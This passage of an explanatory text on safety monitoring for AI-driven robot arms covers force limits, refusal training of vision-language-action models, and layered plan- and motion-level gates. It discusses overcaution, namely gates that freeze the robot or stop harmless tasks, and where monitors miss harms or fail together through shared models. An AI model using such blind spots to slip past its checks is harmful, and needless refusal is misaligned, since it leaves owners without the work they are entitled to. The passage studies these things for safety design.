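In a kitchen, one remaining problem is model error. Suppose the planned stroke passes 5 centimetres from a vase, and the analysis allows for the arm straying up to 2 centimetres. If a sticky patch on the table pushes the arm 6 centimetres off course, the arm can hit the vase, and the guarantee doesn't cover an error that large. The analysis could allow for 6 centimetres, but then the monitor would reject the plan.

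People can also move after the check. If a hand is 30 centimetres from the path of the cloth and can move at 1 m/s, it could reach the path in 0.3 seconds, so a check made before the 19-second slow wipe can rule out contact only for the first 0.3 seconds. The monitor could reject every wipe while someone is at the table, or assume that people keep their hands still. It could also repeat the calculation with new sensor readings as the arm moves, but it would then be acting as an actuator-level monitor.

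A more promising bound allows contact and limits its force. If the arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s, a brief knock to a free hand stays below the pain limit even when the hand is moving towards the arm at 1 m/s. This bound holds for the whole wipe, as long as something in the controller enforces the speed limit.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make the general case against checking motion in advance. They argue that because the trajectory doesn't exist until the control loop runs, an earlier check must be either a simulation, with all the errors of its model, or a worst-case bound that is too conservative for practical use. The claim about worst-case bounds is too strong, since a light, slow arm can satisfy one and still wipe a table.

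### A robot too weak to hurt anyone

Suppose an arm has an effective mass of 0.5 kg, a top speed of 0.2 m/s, and motors that can push with no more than 15 N. The most sensitive body part in the earlier table was the face, with a limit of 65 N and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. If the arm hits a face that can't move away, the collision formula gives

F = 0.2 × √(0.5 × 75,000) ≈ 39 N.

If the motors keep pushing during the contact, the peak rises to about 57 N, which is still below the limit.

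This answers the table case. Every refinement of "wipe the table" is now harmless as far as blunt contact goes, so a plan-level monitor can approve the step without any information about speed. The wipe takes 24 seconds instead of 19, and the robot loses some abilities, such as lifting a 3 kg pot, which weighs 29 N.

An arm with such limits can still put a can of soup in a microwave. In the earlier example, closing the door took 15 N, the most force the task required, and pressing start took 5 N. If the button moves by 5 millimetres, pressing it takes 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 joules of work. An 800-watt oven then delivers 800 joules every second. The energy that starts the fire comes from the oven, so limits on the arm don't limit the damage. Making the arm too weak to press the button would prevent the fire, but the arm could then no longer heat soup.

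A weak arm can still cause harm if its load is dangerous. The pressure limit for the face is 110 N/cm², and a knife tip with an area of 0.01 cm² reaches it at a force of 1.1 N. Once a pan of hot oil has tipped, the oil can burn someone without any further force from the arm.

### What it costs to stop every doubtful case

Even without new sensors or a weaker arm, a monitor can prevent a harm it cannot detect by banning every action that resembles the harmful one. In the earlier example of 1,000 microwave loads, a ban was worthwhile if missing a metal load was more than 49 times as bad as stopping a load needlessly. A kitchen fire could easily be that much worse than a cold dinner, so the ban might be sensible.

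An actuator-level monitor can't apply this ban by itself, however, because its geometric model represents microwaves and cupboards as similar boxes. Suppose the robot puts 9,000 things in cupboards for every 1,000 it puts in the microwave. The monitor would have to stop 10,000 placements to prevent 20 metal loads, which raises the threshold from 49 to 9,980 / 20 = 499. An engineer can lower the threshold again by marking the microwave in the model, but every other harm the monitor can't see needs its own ban, and a robot with enough of these bans would do very little.

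In a factory cell, the robot may never need to handle hot liquids or put anything in an oven. Engineers can then forbid those actions with almost no loss of usefulness, and one monitor may be enough. The argument for two layers is therefore strongest for robots that accept a wide range of instructions.

### Training the model to refuse

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives both the instruction and the camera images, so it has much of the information that each monitor lacks. Training might therefore teach it to refuse dangerous tasks without relying on a monitor.

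Chen and colleagues tested this with HazardArena's matched pairs. They used software to generate refusal demonstrations, in which the arm starts an unsafe task, approaches the relevant area, and returns to a resting position before the commit stage. They then mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of trials that π0 completed on a real arm when trained with and without the refusal demonstrations.

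| Task group | Safe tasks, without refusals | Unsafe tasks, without refusals | Safe tasks, with refusals | Unsafe tasks, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaners | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

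This is a very large improvement, with only two unsafe completions in 500 trials and no overall loss of success on the safe tasks. In simulation, the share of unsafe runs that reached the commit stage fell from 61% to 6% for π0 and from 44% to 3% for VLA-Adapter, which suggests that the models were refusing rather than failing at the last moment.

In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of the unsafe tasks. These failures were concentrated in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions look and sound alike, such as handing an object to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training works well when the two versions differ obviously but is brittle when the difference is subtle. The hardware result for the baby tasks was better, with 0 failures out of 100, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence.

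The refusal demonstrations also came from the same kind of paired scenarios as the tests, so the results provide little evidence about hazards missing from the training.

Kim and colleagues object to relying on training mainly because, when it fails, nothing else stops the model's commands from reaching the motors. A model that mistakes a knife for a spoon may fail to refuse and then hand over the knife. They also note that real-world training data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a model gets little practice with the cases that matter most. Refusal training can make dangerous proposals much rarer, which helps any monitor below the model, but it doesn't provide an independent check.

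### When there is no plan to read

Robots used to have separate stages for perception, planning and control. Li and colleagues describe how vision-language-action models merge these stages into one network. With no written plan, a plan-level monitor receives only the instruction and perhaps an image.

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what VLAs do under these conditions. Their simulated benchmark, separate from the SafeLIBERO tasks used for AEGIS, has four groups of physical tasks with three levels of difficulty. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations from the first two levels. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without breaking any safety constraint. The table shows success rates for π0.5, which did best overall.

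| Physical tasks | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects by a safe part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Interacting with a person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoiding clutter on a table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

Failed trials were often harmless. In the hardest version of the hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of trials and collided in 10.0%. In the other 39% or so, the arm might stop too cautiously, move back and forth until time ran out, or get stuck in an awkward position. A conventional motion planner that received the exact positions of the obstacles succeeded in 87% of trials and never collided. Increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task lowered π0.5's collision rate only from 12.7% to 10.0%. On this evidence, training alone is a poor substitute for a motion check that uses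 accurate geometry.

In other failures, the robot made a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object. Nothing in the motion would trigger an actuator-level monitor. Picking up the wrong bowl does no harm, but fetching a bottle of cleaner instead of water could.

The benchmark's semantic tests used two other models instead of the VLAs. The models received a still image and an instruction, and had to decide whether the action was safe. The table shows how often they refused dangerous instructions.

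| Model | Openly malicious | Physical hazard to predict | Subtle trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

These are weak results for models that might serve as the semantic check on a VLA. They may even overstate the models' ability, because Cui and colleagues report only refusals of dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Larger models can do better, as the judge in HazardArena did with most kinds of hazard.

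The lack of a plan makes plan-level monitoring harder, but an actuator-level monitor still isn't sufficient, since the can in the microwave produces the same joint readings as the jar. A designer could train the VLA to state its next step in words and check that statement, but the motion might not match it.

### Two gates

Kim and colleagues conclude that robots in open-ended settings need separate safety modules. They say every command must pass through these modules before it reaches the motors, and the modules should share no parameters or training with the model they check. They also want engineers to be able to test and replace each module without rebuilding the rest.

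The decision gate and the action gate in their design also work together. In their example of the child and the hot pan, a decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects would freeze the robot. In the coordinated version, the software sets a region around the child that the robot must not enter, with a radius of 1.0 metre for a hot object and 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The decision gate lets the plan continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance, which it does by slowing the arm and finding another route.

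Coordination also reduces needless stops. If each gate independently stops 10% of harmless tasks, the two together stop 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which would frustrate the owner of a kitchen robot.

The paper argues for a design without testing it, so the pan example shows how the gates could cooperate but not how often they would succeed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a decision gate built on a large model may have learned from the same data as the planner and may make the same mistakes. The decision gate may also be slow, so they suggest that the action gate apply cautious limits while the decision gate is still working.

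The argument allows one program to do both jobs if it receives both kinds of information. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would still have to check the plan before the robot acts and the motion while it moves. They regard it as a layered design whose hidden boundaries make it harder to audit. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their claim that layers are "structurally required" hard to refute, because any single program that worked would count as several layers.

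### What two gates guarantee together

Bensalem and colleagues propose a contract for each layer, consisting of an assumption about its input and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The first of their three layers checks the plan against the user's intentions and rules, the second checks the surroundings against the conditions for which the robot is certified, and the third checks the motion against physical limits. A plan-level monitor with an up-to-date symbolic state could do much of the checking in the first two layers, so two guarantees are enough for a simple example.

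Let A be "the approved plan is harmless as written" and B be "the motion stays within its limits". The chain rule of probability gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that the motion guarantee holds in tasks where the plan guarantee does. The rule is exact and doesn't require the two kinds of failure to be independent.

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the plan guarantee fails 20 times and the motion guarantee fails 30 times. The number of tasks with at least one failure depends on how much the failures overlap.

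| Overlap between failures | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 50 |
| As expected from independence | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.951 | About 49 |
| Complete | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 30 |

The probability that both guarantees hold can't be higher than the probability of the less likely one. If the plan guarantee held in only 80% of tasks, both would hold in at most 80%, even with a perfect motion gate. Improving one gate therefore can't make up for a bad one that covers different harms.

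The table also shows that when both guarantees must hold, failures affect fewer tasks if they overlap. Bensalem and colleagues likewise point out that, for layers that share a language model, a calculation that ignores the shared failures is too pessimistic.

The effect is reversed for a harm that either gate could catch. Suppose the first gate misses 2% of dangerous carries of hot oil and the second misses 3%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%, or 0.6 in every 1,000. If the second gate misses everything the first one misses, both miss 20 in every 1,000, about 33 times as many. A backup gate is therefore much less useful if it relies on the same model or camera as the first. Bensalem and colleagues recommend a motion filter whose model of the robot shares nothing with the language model. Using a different language model for each layer helps less, since such models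 learn from much of the same data.

The chain rule gives the probability that both guarantees hold, but the pan of hot oil can burn someone even when they do. Bensalem and colleagues partly address this by having the upper layers send speed limits and forbidden zones down to the motion layer, which applies the strictest of them. A plan-level monitor could use this channel to require more distance from people whenever the pan is hot.

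Engineers would also have to measure the probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody yet has a complete method for this. Each step a language model takes depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply directly. Engineers would have to repeat the measurements whenever a company replaced the language model, because a new model may write different plans and so change how often harmful ones get past the plan-level monitor. A proof about a motion filter can remain valid after that change.
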